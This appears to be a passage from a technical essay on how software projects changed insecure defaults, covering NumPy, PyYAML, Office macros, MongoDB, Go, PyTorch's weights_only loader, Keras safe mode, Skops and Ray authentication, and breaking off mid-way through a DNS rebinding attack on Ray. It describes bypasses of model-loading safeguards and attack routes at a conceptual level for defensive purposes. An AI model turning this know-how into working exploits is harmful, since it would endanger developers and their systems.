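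Launchpad's *CVE 2019-6446* notes that some people did not consider the behaviour a vulnerability, because loading pickled objects from a trusted source is a legitimate use. That use is legitimate, but this doesn't settle what the default should be, since people with trusted files can still load them by adding one argument.

After NumPy's developers turned off the loading of pickled objects by default, files of plain numbers still loaded, but files of objects produced an error unless the user passed `allow_pickle=True`. Keras's function for loading a popular set of film reviews, for example, stopped working until Keras's developers added that argument. NumPy's developers made the change in a patch release, so it also protected users who install only small updates.

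Linux distributors change old releases themselves, so a researcher who infers a default from the version number alone could mistake an unsafe default for a safe one, or the reverse. CentOS patched NumPy 1.14.3 to use the new, safer default, whereas Red Hat's older Python had the certificate check but left it off.

### PyYAML's withdrawn release

PyYAML is a Python library for reading YAML, a text format that programs often use for settings. Its `load` function could call any Python function named in the text, much like pickle. According to the PyYAML project, this had been true since the first release in May 2006, and the documentation had always included a warning in bold type. A restricted alternative, `safe_load`, had also existed from the start.

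In June 2018 the PyYAML maintainers released version 4.1, whose announcement included the item "Make pyyaml safe by default". The plain `load` function now behaved like `safe_load`, and anyone who wanted the old behaviour had to call `danger_load`. The maintainers withdrew the release within days.

The PyYAML team withdrew version 4.1 mainly because of other problems with the release, not complaints about the new default. In *PyYAML 4.2 Release Plan*, ingydotnet (2018), one of the maintainers, explains that the team had rushed 4.1 out to support Python 3.7 and then couldn't build the ready-made packages that many users install. The team was also receiving reports of other faults. ingydotnet learned only after the release that it included the change to `load`.

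ingydotnet supported the aim but wanted more time, describing `load` as "a big can of gasoline, but nothing's on fire". The name `danger_load` also seemed misleading for people who used it on their own files. The team put out version 3.13 in July with support for Python 3.7 and the old `load`, so users who needed a working library didn't have to wait for an agreement about its defaults. Changing the default then took three more years:

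| Version | What `yaml.load(text)` does |
|---|---|
| 3.13, July 2018 | Loads the text and can call any function it names |
| 5.1, March 2019 | Gives a warning and uses a new, partly restricted loader |
| 6.0, October 2021 | Fails, because the caller must name a loader |

FullLoader, the new loader in 5.1, was a compromise. It accepted more kinds of Python object than `safe_load`, and its developers did not expect it to break existing code. They still had to repair it in 5.2. According to the change log, some related functions had kept using the old default, and the developers removed another feature from FullLoader to make it safer.

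The warning also reached people who couldn't act on it directly. One day after the release, a user of another project saw the warning because that project's code called `load`, and opened the issue *yaml.load() deprecation warning after updating to pyyaml v5.1 (released 13/03/19)* (2019). A maintainer confirmed the problem and invited someone to contribute a fix. A warning can therefore work by embarrassing developers, because users pester them when their code triggers it. PyTorch later made its own change to file loading in stages.

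PyYAML 6.0 removed the default by requiring callers to name a loader, but programmers can still name the unsafe one. In 2021 one commenter cited TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, as an example of the harm done by PyYAML's delay in changing `load`. Another pointed out that TensorFlow had called `unsafe_load` by name, so changing `load` earlier wouldn't have protected it.

### The pause over Office macros

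Macros are small programs inside Word, Excel and other Office documents. Businesses use them to automate routine work, but attackers also use them to install malicious software. Office used to show a warning bar with a button for enabling a document's macros, so an attacker only had to persuade the reader to click it. A stricter setting existed, but Sophos notes it was off by default and awkward for small businesses and home users to turn on.

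In February 2022 Microsoft announced that Office on Windows would by default block macros in files from the internet. Windows attaches a hidden label, the Mark of the Web, to such files. When a user opens a labelled file that contains macros, Office shows a notice with no button to enable them. Users who trust the file can still tick "Unblock" in its Windows properties, but this takes several steps instead of one click.

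The block reached preview users in April. In early July, after some of them noticed that it was gone, Microsoft confirmed that it had rolled the change back in response to feedback. Redmond Magazine's *Microsoft Reverses Office Macro Blocking Decision* (2022) reports one user's complaint that the new notice gave no way to enable an Excel macro they had written so that coworkers could update a stock document. Microsoft described the rollback as temporary. The rollout to the main channel began on 27 July, according to Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office*, and the slowest business channel followed in January 2023.

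Microsoft also let macros keep running after the change in documents where the user had already enabled them. This avoided interrupting established work, but it left in place any mistakes users had made about which documents to trust.

*How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World*, by the security company Proofpoint, reports that attackers' use of macro-enabled attachments fell by about 66% between October 2021 and June 2022. Campaigns using the most common kind of macro fell from just under 70 in October to just over 21 in June, according to Computer Weekly.

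This is a large fall, but it came before the main rollout. Attackers may have moved early because of the announcement, as Proofpoint believes, but the activity of a few big criminal groups can also shift such small numbers. Over the same period, campaigns using shortcut files and container files (single files that hold others, such as disk images) rose by nearly 175%. A document taken out of a container may lack the Mark of the Web, in which case Office doesn't block its macros. Proofpoint's figures are good evidence that attackers changed their methods, but they don't show how many fewer people got infected.

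### Starting with new customers

For years, administrators who managed staff accounts in Microsoft's cloud directory had to turn on multifactor authentication themselves. It requires a second proof of identity, such as approval on a phone, so a stolen password isn't enough to sign in. *Introducing security defaults* (Weinert, 2020) reports that at most about 9% of organisational users ever encountered multifactor authentication, despite years of publicity. Many small businesses only wanted working email and had nobody to look after security.

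In October 2019 Microsoft began creating new tenants with "security defaults" turned on. These require every user to register for multifactor authentication and block old programs that don't support it. By January 2020 more than 60,000 new tenants had the defaults and another 5,000 had opted in. Only a few hundred had opted out, mostly to use more advanced controls. Microsoft later reported that 94% of 20 million customers on free tenants keep the defaults.

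That is a high rate for a protection that interrupts people at work. One reason may be that an administrator decides for the whole organisation, so an employee who dislikes the extra step can't turn it off alone. Programmers, by contrast, can often turn off a coding agent's prompts themselves.

Existing tenants kept their old settings for more than two and a half years. In May 2022 Microsoft announced that it would extend the defaults to tenants whose administrators had never changed a security setting, which would protect another 60 million accounts. Administrators could postpone the change for 14 days or opt out. Weinert explains in *Raising the Baseline Security for all Organizations in the World* (2022) that Microsoft would start with tenants that weren't actively using the old programs. The change would disrupt these organisations least, so a smooth start would be little evidence of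 how the rest would respond.

By then, more than 30 million organisations had the defaults, and Weinert reports that they suffered 80% less compromise than the overall population of tenants. The comparison has problems in both directions. The overall population includes the protected tenants, which makes the defaults look less effective than they are. If s is the share of tenants with the defaults, and the overall rate of compromise is 1, then:

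```
rate among the other tenants = (1 − 0.2 × s) / (1 − s)
```

If half of all tenants had the defaults, the other half would be compromised at 1.8 times the overall rate, and tenants with the defaults would have 89% less compromise than those without them.

But the groups also differed in other ways. Most protected tenants were new, so they may have been smaller, with fewer accounts to attack and fewer old passwords that criminals had obtained. Weinert doesn't say whether the 80% is per tenant or per account, which matters if the sizes differ. Some organisations had opted in, presumably because they cared about security, and those that opted out had left the protected group. Microsoft could have avoided these problems by extending the defaults to old tenants in random order and comparing those it had reached with those still waiting.

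Weinert's other statistic, that more than 99.9% of hacked accounts lacked multifactor authentication, needs similar care, because most accounts of any kind lacked it. If 9% of all accounts had it and 0.1% of hacked accounts did, accounts with it were about 99% less likely to be hacked. Some of that difference may be because careful organisations were safer for other reasons too. Multifactor authentication almost certainly works, but it is uncertain how much of the 80% came from changing the default.

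### MongoDB and the ransom attacks

Early versions of the database program MongoDB accepted connections from any network without asking for a password. This was convenient when an application and its database ran on different machines. Users objected early. In the bug report *mongod should not bind to 0.0.0.0 by default*, jonash asked for a local-only default to protect "stupid people (like me)" from a serious security problem. Security Affairs' *MongoDB admins exposed 600 terabytes of data by using un-patched versions* quotes a 2012 report in which Roman Shtylman made the same request.

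MongoDB's developers first changed the configuration file that came with the program. *The MongoDB hack and the importance of secure defaults* (Kadlec, 2017) dates this change to version 2.6, when the file began limiting the database to connections from its own machine. The program itself still listened on every network unless a file or option restricted it.

Many MongoDB databases remained exposed after the safer configuration file was introduced. In 2015 Shodan, which runs a search engine for devices on the internet, counted nearly 30,000 open databases in *It's the Data, Stupid!* and expected the safer file to solve the problem gradually. Its later *It's Still the Data, Stupid!* found at least 35,000, and the most common version among them was 3.0.7, which came with the safer file. Shodan suggests that people had upgraded the program but kept their old configuration files. Others may have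 opened the database on purpose so that an application could reach it, but not set a password.

Around the end of 2016, attackers began copying or deleting open databases and demanding payment in Bitcoin. They hit more than 33,000 within weeks, according to SecurityWeek's *MongoDB Tightens Security Amid New Database Attacks*. By May 2017 MongoDB's developers had changed the program's own default in a test version, and ordinary users got the change in version 3.6 late that year. The timing suggests that the attacks made an old request more urgent, although MongoDB's record of the change, *Bind to localhost by default* (2017), doesn't mention them.

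Users who needed remote connections could restore them with one option, `--bind_ip_all`. Until they did, applications on other machines could fail with the error "Connection refused", which doesn't identify the cause. Unhelpful errors are common. Chen and colleagues cite research in which nearly half of one class of errors from changed behaviour had no meaningful message. MongoDB's developers planned a server warning that explained how to fix the problem. But they overlooked a comment in the configuration file with the old instruction to disable the address line for remote access, which no longer worked after the 3.6 release.

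TNW's *MongoDB 3.6 comes hardened against database ransomware by default* (2017) was too optimistic in declaring that ransom attacks on exposed databases would no longer be an issue. The new default couldn't close databases that ran older versions or that were opened by their configuration files. Shodan had already found that exposure could fail to fall after a safer default was introduced.

### Go's declared versions

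The Go programming language has a more systematic method. Every Go project has a file called `go.mod`, which records the version of Go the project was written for. When a programmer builds the project with a newer version, Go uses the defaults from the recorded version where it can. Go calls the individual settings GODEBUG settings.

For example, Go 1.24 stopped accepting RSA encryption keys shorter than 1,024 bits, because short keys are easier to break. The setting `rsa1024min` controls this. Suppose a project uses a 512-bit key and its `go.mod` file reads:

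```
module example.com/keys

go 1.23
```

| Version in `go.mod` | Version that builds the program | 512-bit key |
|---|---|---|
| 1.23 | 1.23 | Accepted |
| 1.23 | 1.24 | Accepted |
| 1.24 | 1.24 | Rejected |
| 1.24, with `rsa1024min=0` added | 1.24 | Accepted |

The system is designed for the case in the second row, where a programmer installs Go 1.24, with all its other fixes, and the program keeps working. This answers the argument that breaking changes keep people on old releases. The weakness is that until someone edits the line, the project keeps accepting short keys, just as it would without the upgrade, and a programmer who has just installed the latest Go might reasonably assume otherwise.

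One way Go's developers limit the damage is by removing some compatibility settings, which they keep for at least two years. Go 1.22, for instance, raised the oldest acceptable version of TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, from 1.0 to 1.2. A project that declared Go 1.21 could keep the old minimum through Go 1.26, but Go removed the setting in 1.27. The documentation gives no end date for `rsa1024min`.

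When the developers add a setting in a security release, the new behaviour applies to every project, regardless of the version it declares. They did this when they limited the number of cookies in a web request, because an attacker could overwhelm a server by sending too many.

Many settings also have a counter that records how often the old behaviour affected a running program. If the counter stays at zero during normal use, the programmer has some evidence that the project can safely adopt the new default.

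Having such a system doesn't guarantee that anyone uses it. Since version 1.20, Go has been able to reject archives with unsafe file paths, which could place files outside the intended folder. The protection is still off by default, and the documentation says only that a future version may turn it on.

### Defaults that nobody changed

The methods left different groups of people with the old behaviour:

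| Case | Method | Who could keep the old behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Python's HTTPS check | Immediate, with an override | Programs or whole machines that used the override |
| NumPy | Immediate, with an override | Programs that pass `allow_pickle=True` |
| PyYAML | Warning, then a required choice | Programs that name the unsafe loader |
| Office macros | Gradual rollout with a pause | Users who unblock a file or had already trusted it |
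| Microsoft tenants | New customers first | Old tenants until 2022, and those that opt out |
| MongoDB | Configuration file, then the program | Anyone with an older file that opens the database |
| Go | The project's declared version | Projects with an old version line, until Go removes the setting |

People who stayed on an old release kept the old default, except where Microsoft controlled the service. Changing a default immediately protects the most people who upgrade but gives them the least time to prepare. Exempting existing users causes less disruption but doesn't protect the group most likely to have old, exposed systems. Exemptions work best with an end date, as Microsoft's extension and some of Go's settings show.

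All the maintainers let users restore the old behavior, and most had offered a safe alternative long before making it the default. The changes to Python's HTTPS check, NumPy, PyYAML and MongoDB also followed vulnerability reports or attacks. These cases don't show that such conditions lead to change, because the same conditions may be just as common among defaults that never changed.

Gaynor's 2014 proposal left out Python's mail functions because mail servers had invalid certificates more often than web servers did. Gaynor (2024), in *Python standard library defaults to insecure TLS for mail protocols*, says the exclusion was meant to limit breakage and get the proposal approved, and was never intended to be permanent. Like the web functions, the mail functions already had a safe option, an override and a history of vulnerability reports.

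The discussion in Python's *Enable TLS certificate validation by default for SMTP/IMAP/FTP/POP/NNTP protocols* includes a rough count in which about 35% of encrypted servers for sending mail appeared to have self-signed certificates, compared with 24% of encrypted web servers. The difference is modest, and a count of servers doesn't show how many people use each one. The change also faced practical obstacles. In 2022 one developer hoped to make it in Python 3.11, but the deadline for new features was 11 days away and the developer had no time to write a formal proposal. Another wanted a longer test period and a migration plan.

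The default was still in place in April 2026. *Testing TLS validation in smtplib with smtps-proxy* (2026) describes how its author noticed the documentation's advice to supply safe settings that month, after more than ten years of running a program that sends email notifications.

A fairer study would start with a list of old warnings and follow every default on it, changed or not. Suppose, with invented numbers, that users reported 100 insecure defaults ten years ago, and that maintainers have since changed 20 of them after an average of four years. The other 80 remain unchanged, but someone who reads only the release notes would see just the 20 changes and conclude that maintainers take about four years to act on a warning.

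## Loading model files in PyTorch

For most of PyTorch's history, `torch.load` passed every file to pickle with no restrictions. The developers wrote a safer loader in 2022 and made it the default in 2025.

### From option to default

The PyTorch release notes list the `weights_only` option as new in version 1.13, which PyTorch (2022) announced on 28 October 2022. *Use weights_only for torch.load checkpoints*, a 2026 code change in onnxruntime, a program for running trained models, dates the option to PyTorch 1.10, but the release notes are the better authority.

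PyTorch's *Add `weights_only` option to `torch.load`* introduced the option, which allowed numbers, text, lists, dictionaries and PyTorch's own tensor types. Its description doesn't explain why the protection was off by default. One likely reason is that users had no way to approve other types. If a file contained even one NumPy array, they had to give up on the file or turn the protection off.

According to its release notes, PyTorch 2.4 removed that obstacle in July 2024 by letting users add trusted types to the permitted list. It also showed a warning for any call that didn't specify `weights_only`. PyTorch's own code contained such calls, so some users saw warnings about lines they hadn't written. The developers fixed this in the next release, according to PyTorch's *pypi torch 2.4.1*.

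The new default entered PyTorch's test builds in late 2024. As an example of the danger, mikaylagawarecki cited an attack at ByteDance, TikTok's owner, in which an intern hid code in saved models to disrupt training on a large cluster. Ordinary users got the change in version 2.6, released on 29 January 2025. PyTorch (2025) called it an important security improvement that would break compatibility.

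The protection was therefore optional for 27 months. Changing the default earlier would have stopped people from loading files that needed other types, so some of the delay was useful. But the developers could have written the approval feature sooner, and once they had it, they changed the default within about six months.

### How the restricted loader works

A PyTorch file is normally a ZIP archive. The numbers that make up the tensors are in separate files inside it, and a pickle file called `data.pkl` contains the instructions for putting them together. The restricted loader works through these steps:

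1. It opens the archive and finds `data.pkl`.
2. It reads the instructions in order and carries out the simple ones, such as creating a number or a list.
3. When an instruction names a function or class, it looks for that name on a list of permitted ones instead of importing it.
4. If the name is on the list, the loader can use it, for example to rebuild a tensor from the stored numbers.
5. If the name isn't on the list, loading stops with an error.

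A malicious file that names `os.system` fails at the last step, before the loader reaches the instruction to call it.

| Contents of the file | Result with the restricted loader | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| A table of ordinary tensors | Loads | Nothing needed |
| NumPy arrays or special kinds of tensor | Fails at first | Approve the types the file needs |
| A whole model object | Fails | Use `weights_only=False` if the source is trusted |

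A user who trusts a type called `MyTensor` can approve it for one file:

```
with torch.serialization.safe_globals([MyTensor]):
    data = torch.load("model.pt")
```

Approving only the names a file needs keeps the other restrictions on, but it can take several attempts. PyTorch provides a function that lists these names, but it can miss types that the file creates during loading, such as some NumPy number types. For those types, the name the user must approve also depends on the installed version of NumPy.

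The error message lists two options, both to be used only with a file from a trusted source. The first is a one-word override, setting `weights_only` to False, which according to the message "will likely succeed" but could run arbitrary code. The safer fix, approving the missing type, is listed second.

Even under the new default, PyTorch doesn't automatically use the restricted loader when a call supplies its own version of pickle through the `pickle_module` argument.

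### How many models it rejects

Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025) give the best estimate of how often the restriction stops models from loading, in *PickleBall*. They were able to examine 1,426 of the 1,500 most popular Hugging Face repositories that offered models only as pickle files. In 219 (15.4%), at least one model needed a function or class that the restricted loader doesn't permit. People downloaded those repositories 79.6 million times in a month.

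The share of users who run into an error could be well below 15.4%. A repository counted toward that figure if even one of its files was rejected, including a file few people load, such as saved training settings. The sample also left out repositories that offer the same model in a safer format.

In a second test, Kellas and colleagues tried 84 malicious models and 252 harmless ones from 16 libraries. The restricted loader blocked all 84 malicious models but also 95 of the harmless ones. Those 95 were all the harmless models from four libraries: flair (text), PyAnnote (audio), and two versions of YOLO (image recognition). Every harmless model from the other 12 libraries loaded.

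A few maintainers therefore have a lot of influence over how well PyTorch's default works. If flair's developers turn the protection off inside their library, all their users lose it, but if they switched to a format that the restricted loader accepts, all those users could keep it without learning that it exists.

Kellas and colleagues built PickleBall, a tool that could reduce this conflict. It analyses a library's source code to work out which functions and classes its models need, then permits only those. PickleBall loaded 201 of the 252 harmless models, compared with 157 for PyTorch's loader, and also blocked all 84 malicious ones. It loaded 17 of the 18 flair models. But the researchers had to edit the source code of five libraries by hand before PickleBall could analyse them, so it isn't yet a simple replacement.

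Scanners caught fewer of the malicious files. One missed 9 of the 84, and another missed 40. Scanners check for functions on a list of known dangers, so an attacker can get past them by using a function that isn't listed. The restricted loader rejects any function that nobody has approved, including harmless ones.

### Overrides in other projects

Some developers responded to the new default by restoring the old one. Flair's loading function turns off the restricted loader, so flair users get unrestricted loading even with the latest PyTorch, without typing `weights_only=False` themselves.

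vviitani-amd proposed the same override for fairseq, a library for language and speech models, to keep its code working as before. The error that prompted this came from a call to PyTorch Hub, which downloads a project from GitHub and runs its loading code. The user had therefore already run fairseq's code by the time PyTorch rejected the model file. The restriction could still have helped if someone had tampered with the file but not the code.

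gimdonghui (2025), in *Fix*, wrote a similar patch for the speech library Coqui TTS. It changed the loading line to:

```
torch.load(f, map_location=map_location, **kwargs, weights_only=False)
```

Here `**kwargs` passes along any extra options from the calling code. If that code sets `weights_only=True`, Python raises an error because the same option appears twice. The patch therefore turns the protection off and prevents callers from turning it back on.

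An administrator can undo such overrides by setting the environment variable `TORCH_FORCE_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD` to 1. Every `torch.load` call then uses the restricted loader, even if it specifies `weights_only=False`, but models that need the old loader will stop working.

In 2026 the onnxruntime developers added the safe option, `weights_only=True`, to two scripts, which use it if the installed version of PyTorch supports it. This mainly helps people with versions before 2.6, which still have the old, unsafe default.

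There doesn't seem to be a published count of either response, and these examples can't provide a rate because projects that needed an override left patches and complaints, while projects whose files kept loading had nothing to report. A search for `weights_only=False` would be hard to interpret, since some programmers may have added it in 2024 just to silence the warning. A useful count would also separate functions that load only a project's own models from functions that load any file a user supplies, where an override is more dangerous.

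### Flaws in the restricted loader

The restricted loader has also had security flaws. One of them, CVE-2025-32434, let a malicious file run code even when the user had set `weights_only=True`. It affected versions up to 2.5.1, and PyTorch's developers fixed it in 2.6. Users who had opted in before then were less safe than they thought, as is anyone who still relies on the option in an old version.

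GitLab's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* describes a later flaw, in which a malicious file could corrupt memory during restricted loading and potentially run code. An attacker might also find a harmful way to combine functions that the loader permits, although Kellas and colleagues knew of no such attack.

These flaws are a reason to install updates, but not to return to the old default of unrestricted pickle, which an attacker can exploit without finding a flaw. In the announcement, mikaylagawarecki rightly promised only an incremental improvement in safety.

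### Safetensors

Hugging Face's safetensors file format avoids much of this problem. The company released it in September 2022, a month before PyTorch added its restricted loader. A safetensors file can't call functions, so there is no unsafe mode to turn on. The user still needs code that defines the model's structure, and that code can be malicious.

Kellas and colleagues also found that in March 2025, about 45% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads still contained pickle models. Repositories with only pickle models had more than 400 million downloads a month, and those with both pickle and safetensors had 1.7 billion. Pickle files therefore remained widely available, but download counts don't measure how often people loaded them, because someone who downloads from a repository with both formats may use only the safetensors file. *DITTO* (2026), a paper on model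 scanning, still describes pickle as widely used for exchanging models.

Since PyTorch 2.13, released in July 2026, `torch.load` can read safetensors files directly, which used to require a separate library (PyTorch, 2026). The developers have changed the default for reading files, but `torch.save` still uses pickle by default, according to PyTorch's current documentation. Programmers who save a model in the simplest way therefore still create pickle files.

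### Safe modes in Keras and Skops

Keras, a library for building neural networks, has a default that sounds even more reassuring than PyTorch's. Its `safe_mode` option, introduced in version 2.13, is on unless the user turns it off. It is supposed to stop Keras from loading the Python code that a model's author can include in Lambda layers.

Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025), in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, examined how well such protections work. They reviewed five popular frameworks: Keras, TensorFlow, PyTorch, scikit-learn and XGBoost. They then looked for flaws in the two tools that promised security while loading a complete model. These were Keras's safe mode and Skops, a Hugging Face library for saving scikit-learn models, which asks users to approve unfamiliar types. They found six previously unknown flaws, all of which could let a malicious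 model run code:

| Tool | Flaw | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|
| Keras | A model file could present an ordinary Python function as a layer, and Keras would run it | 3.9 |
| Keras | A file could use Keras's own functions to turn safe mode off during loading | A release after 3.9 |
| Keras | Safe mode had no effect on files in the older HDF5 format | 3.11.3 |
| Skops | A file could reach dangerous parts of Python through an object that looked harmless | 0.12.0 |
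| Skops | The security check and the loader could read the same function's name differently | 0.12.0 |
| Skops | A tool for documenting models loaded some files with an unsafe pickle-based library, without telling the user | 0.13.0 |

The HDF5 flaw is the most troubling for anyone relying on a default. Keras accepted `safe_mode=True` for HDF5 files but ignored it without a warning, so an attacker could bypass safe mode just by using the older format. When Digregorio and colleagues reported this, Google's security team declined to treat it as a vulnerability and said safe mode wasn't reliable enough to count as a security boundary. The Keras developers disagreed and fixed it, and safe mode now covers both formats.

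Many people may not have the fix. After Keras 3.9 came out, several versions from 2023 still had far more downloads than most of the newer ones. Digregorio and colleagues acknowledge that this is only weak evidence about the number of users, because automated systems can download the same version repeatedly.

Keras and Skops both describe models in JSON and turn those descriptions back into working Python objects, so a malicious description can cause harm, even though many people consider JSON safer than pickle. The risk depends on how much a file can make the loader do. PyTorch's restricted loader allows much less than Keras does, but users have to get the model's structure from somewhere else.

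### Model hubs and remote code

Digregorio and colleagues also reviewed five hubs, services for finding and downloading shared models: Hugging Face Hub, Kaggle Models, TensorFlow Hub, Keras Hub and PyTorch Hub. Only Hugging Face documented any scanning for malicious models. PyTorch Hub runs Python code from whichever GitHub repository the user names, without scanning it, although PyTorch's developers restrict what a model file can do when it is loaded through a different function.

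With Hugging Face's permission, Digregorio and colleagues uploaded an example attack for each of the six flaws they had found, several weeks after the flaws became public. Hugging Face labelled three of the files "Unsafe". One never received a final label because a scanner didn't finish, and two Skops files that could run code were labelled "Safe". None of the scanners supported the Skops format, so "Safe" meant only that they had found nothing. The scanners also marked harmless Lambda layers as unsafe, which could lead users to ignore their warnings.

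Some Hugging Face models come with their own Python code. Transformers, the company's model library, runs that code only if the user changes `trust_remote_code` from its default of `False` to `True`. The code can then do anything the user can, even if the weights are in a safetensors file. The option's name makes clear what the user is agreeing to, but programmers still turn it on for convenience.

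| Tool | Current default | Main remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch's `torch.load` | Restricted loader | Flaws in the loader, and libraries that turn it off |
| Safetensors | No code in the file | Malicious code that comes separately |
| Keras, `.keras` format | Safe mode on | Ways around safe mode |
| Keras, HDF5 format | Safe mode on | The same, and versions before 3.11.3 that ignore the setting |
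| Transformers | `trust_remote_code=False` | Users who turn it on for code they haven't checked |
| PyTorch Hub | Runs the repository's code | Any malicious repository |

### Does a safer default make people careless?

Digregorio and colleagues surveyed 62 people, 53 of whom had experience loading or sharing models. They didn't tell participants that the study was about security. They showed four short programs to the 53 with experience and asked how comfortable they would be using each one to load a shared model, and why.

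| Option in the program | Average comfort, from 1 to 10 | Concerned about code execution |
|---|---|---|
| Keras, `safe_mode=False` | 4.5 | 44 of 53 |
| Keras, `safe_mode=True` | 7.8 | 8 of 53 |
| PyTorch, `weights_only=False` | 5.9 | 28 of 53 |
| PyTorch, `weights_only=True` | 7.0 | 13 of 53 |

Eight people still worried about code execution with safe mode on, and four of them were security specialists. More than 90% of the non-specialists didn't raise it as a concern. In a separate question, 39 of the 53 respondents said they would feel more comfortable loading models from a hub such as Hugging Face.

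It is reasonable to feel safer with a protection turned on, but it is worrying that so many people stopped thinking about code execution altogether, even though researchers had found several ways around safe mode. The survey was small, its participants came from social media and personal contacts, and it measured what they said about short programs, so it doesn't show that they would load more dangerous files.

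The names of the settings seem to affect how much people worry about them. Setting `safe_mode` to False in Keras or `weights_only` to False in PyTorch allows a file to run code, but 44 people worried about this with Keras and only 28 with PyTorch. Turning off "safe mode" sounds dangerous, while turning off "weights only" sounds like a technical choice about what to load. However, the name "safe mode" may reassure people too much when the setting is on. The programs also differed in other ways, so a fair test would use the same library and change only the name.

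False confidence does more harm than good only if it changes people's behaviour enough to outweigh the protection. Let e be the share of malicious files that a loader stops, and k the number of untrusted files people load compared with before:

```
exposure compared with before = k × (1 − e)
```

If the loader stops 90% of malicious files, people would be worse off only if they loaded more than ten times as many untrusted files, or more than twice as many if it stops half. PyTorch's loader stopped every malicious file in the test by Kellas and colleagues, but attackers may get better at evading it now that it is the default. Digregorio and colleagues criticize "safe" labels, but they too consider partial protection a step forward.

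The calculation is very different for HDF5 files in older versions of Keras, where safe mode blocked nothing, so any extra risk people took because of its name made them worse off. PyTorch's default is less likely to cause this problem because programmers rarely see it. The line `torch.load("model.pt")` contains no reassuring word, and someone who doesn't know the loader has changed has no reason to become less careful.

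## Network access in Ray and the Model Context Protocol

Most model files don't need to run code while PyTorch loads them, so PyTorch can block code from running without affecting most users. Ray is harder to make safe by default because its purpose is to run code that people send to it.

Ray spreads an AI computation over a cluster, a group of machines that work together. One machine, the head node, starts the cluster, and the others join it as worker nodes. According to the Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Welcomes Ray*, a cluster can have anything from one machine to thousands. A researcher who wants to train a model on one might type:

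```
ray job submit --address http://10.0.0.5:8265 -- python train.py
```

The cluster then runs `train.py`. The dashboard, which people use to monitor and control the cluster, uses port 8265. Until November 2025, Ray had no built-in way to check who sent a command, so anyone whose machine could reach that port could run any program on the cluster.

### Anyscale's case against a login

In November 2023, security researchers published five vulnerability reports about Ray. Each had a CVE number, its identifier in a public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Anyscale, a company that Ray's creators founded, had fixed four of the five by the end of the month. The fifth, CVE-2023-48022, was the missing login.

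Anyscale's *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) explains why the company considers Ray's lack of built-in authentication neither a vulnerability nor a bug. Ray is designed to run code that users submit remotely, so anyone who can submit a job can already do anything the cluster can do. One of the bugs that Anyscale did fix let people run code by sending the dashboard a malformed request, but it gave them no extra power because they could have run the same code through the dashboard normally. On this view, security depends on which machines can reach the cluster, and firewalls and private networks outside Ray should control that.

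Anyscale also feared that operators might trust a login too much and neglect to secure the network, which would leave them with only a "facade of security".

The login that Ray eventually added partly supports this argument. Everyone who uses a cluster logs in with the same secret, which never expires. The secret is sent unencrypted unless the operator adds encryption, so anyone who can watch the traffic can copy it. Ray's developers still tell users not to expose a cluster to the internet without encryption.

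The argument is weaker as a reason for having no login at all. An operator can use both a firewall and a login, so that the login helps if the firewall fails. As with PyTorch's restricted loader, false confidence would cancel this benefit only if it made people much more careless. In the same post, Anyscale conceded that reasonable people could disagree and promised to add authentication in a future release as a second line of defence.

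### Attacks on exposed clusters

TechTarget's *Unpatched flaw in Anyscale's Ray AI framework under attack* describes a March 2024 report by the security company Oligo that attackers were exploiting Ray's lack of a login to take over clusters. The first cryptocurrency miner Oligo noticed dated from 21 February 2024, on a machine that had accepted outside connections since September 2023. Oligo suggested that the break-in might have begun before anyone published the vulnerability, but the open port shows only that the machine was exposed by September.

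Oligo reported thousands of compromised servers, but told TechTarget it had observed around 500 exposed addresses. Both figures could be right, because one address can give access to a cluster of many machines. Anyscale replied that none of its customers had reported related malicious activity. This offers little reassurance to people who run the free software themselves, because Anyscale manages authentication for customers of its hosted service.

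Anyscale responded to the attacks within days by adding a command, `ray check-open-ports`, to Ray 2.11. According to Ray's *Releases*, the command looks for ports open to the public. TechTarget calls the response an authentication tool, but it did not add a login. The command could help an operator who suspected a problem, but one who wrongly believed that the cluster was private had no particular reason to run it.

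Anyscale's argument depended on operators keeping their clusters on a trusted network, and these attacks show that some did not. An optional login might not have protected many of these clusters, because operators who left a control port open to the internet by mistake might also have left the login off. A login that was on by default would have helped them more.

### An optional token and a rejected vulnerability

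Ray added a login in version 2.52.0, released on 26 November 2025, almost two years after Anyscale promised it. The login uses a token, a secret string that machines and users send with each request. The cluster rejects any request with a missing or wrong token.

Token authentication in Ray was opt-in. Ray's *Token Authentication* lists "disabled" as the default mode, and *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray* (Saglam, 2025), a post on Anyscale's blog, tells readers to set `RAY_AUTH_MODE=token`. The post also says that the feature would first "ship as an opt-out to ease migration" and later become the default. "Opt-out" was probably a slip, but someone who read only the end of the announcement could have thought that a new cluster was protected.

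Anyscale's reason for leaving clusters open had also changed. In 2023 it argued that a login might do harm. By 2025 it had built a login and planned to turn it on for everyone, and the only reason it gave for waiting was to make the change easier for existing users.

A day after the release, the security company VulnCheck published CVE-2025-34351, which described Ray's disabled token authentication as an insecure default. In *anyscale ray token authentication disabled by default insecure configuration*, VulnCheck credits Jonathan Leitschuh with the report, rates the severity 9.3 out of 10, and notes that Ray's developers already planned to change the default.

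The entry lasted less than a week. According to its history on OpenCVE (2025), VulnCheck rejected it on 2 December at the request of MITRE, which runs the CVE catalogue. The stated reason was that the entry "did not identify a valid vulnerability based on the vendor's product security model". A week later, VulnCheck added a second reason, that the entry conflicted with the original one about the missing login.

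The second reason is more convincing, since both entries describe the same unprotected network access. The first reason shows only that Ray was working as its developers intended, because they assumed a trusted network. The default could still be a poor one, and they were already planning to replace it. NVD's *CVE-2023-48022 Detail* (2023), the original entry, remains in the US government's vulnerability database, labeled "Disputed" with a note of the developers' position.

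### How a web page could reach Ray on a laptop

On 17 August 2026 CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, added a different Ray flaw, CVE-2025-62593, to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting. SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Ray framework allows remote code execution* (2026) reports that CISA gave federal agencies three days to fix it. The flaw affected developers who ran Ray on their own computers.

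Ray can be at risk even if its dashboard listens only on the loopback address, because the developer's web browser is on the same computer and runs scripts from every site the developer visits. Browsers normally stop a script on one site from controlling another. An attack called DNS rebinding gets around this by changing what a site's name refers to:

1. The developer opens a page or an advert that loads a script from `http://attacker.example:8265`.
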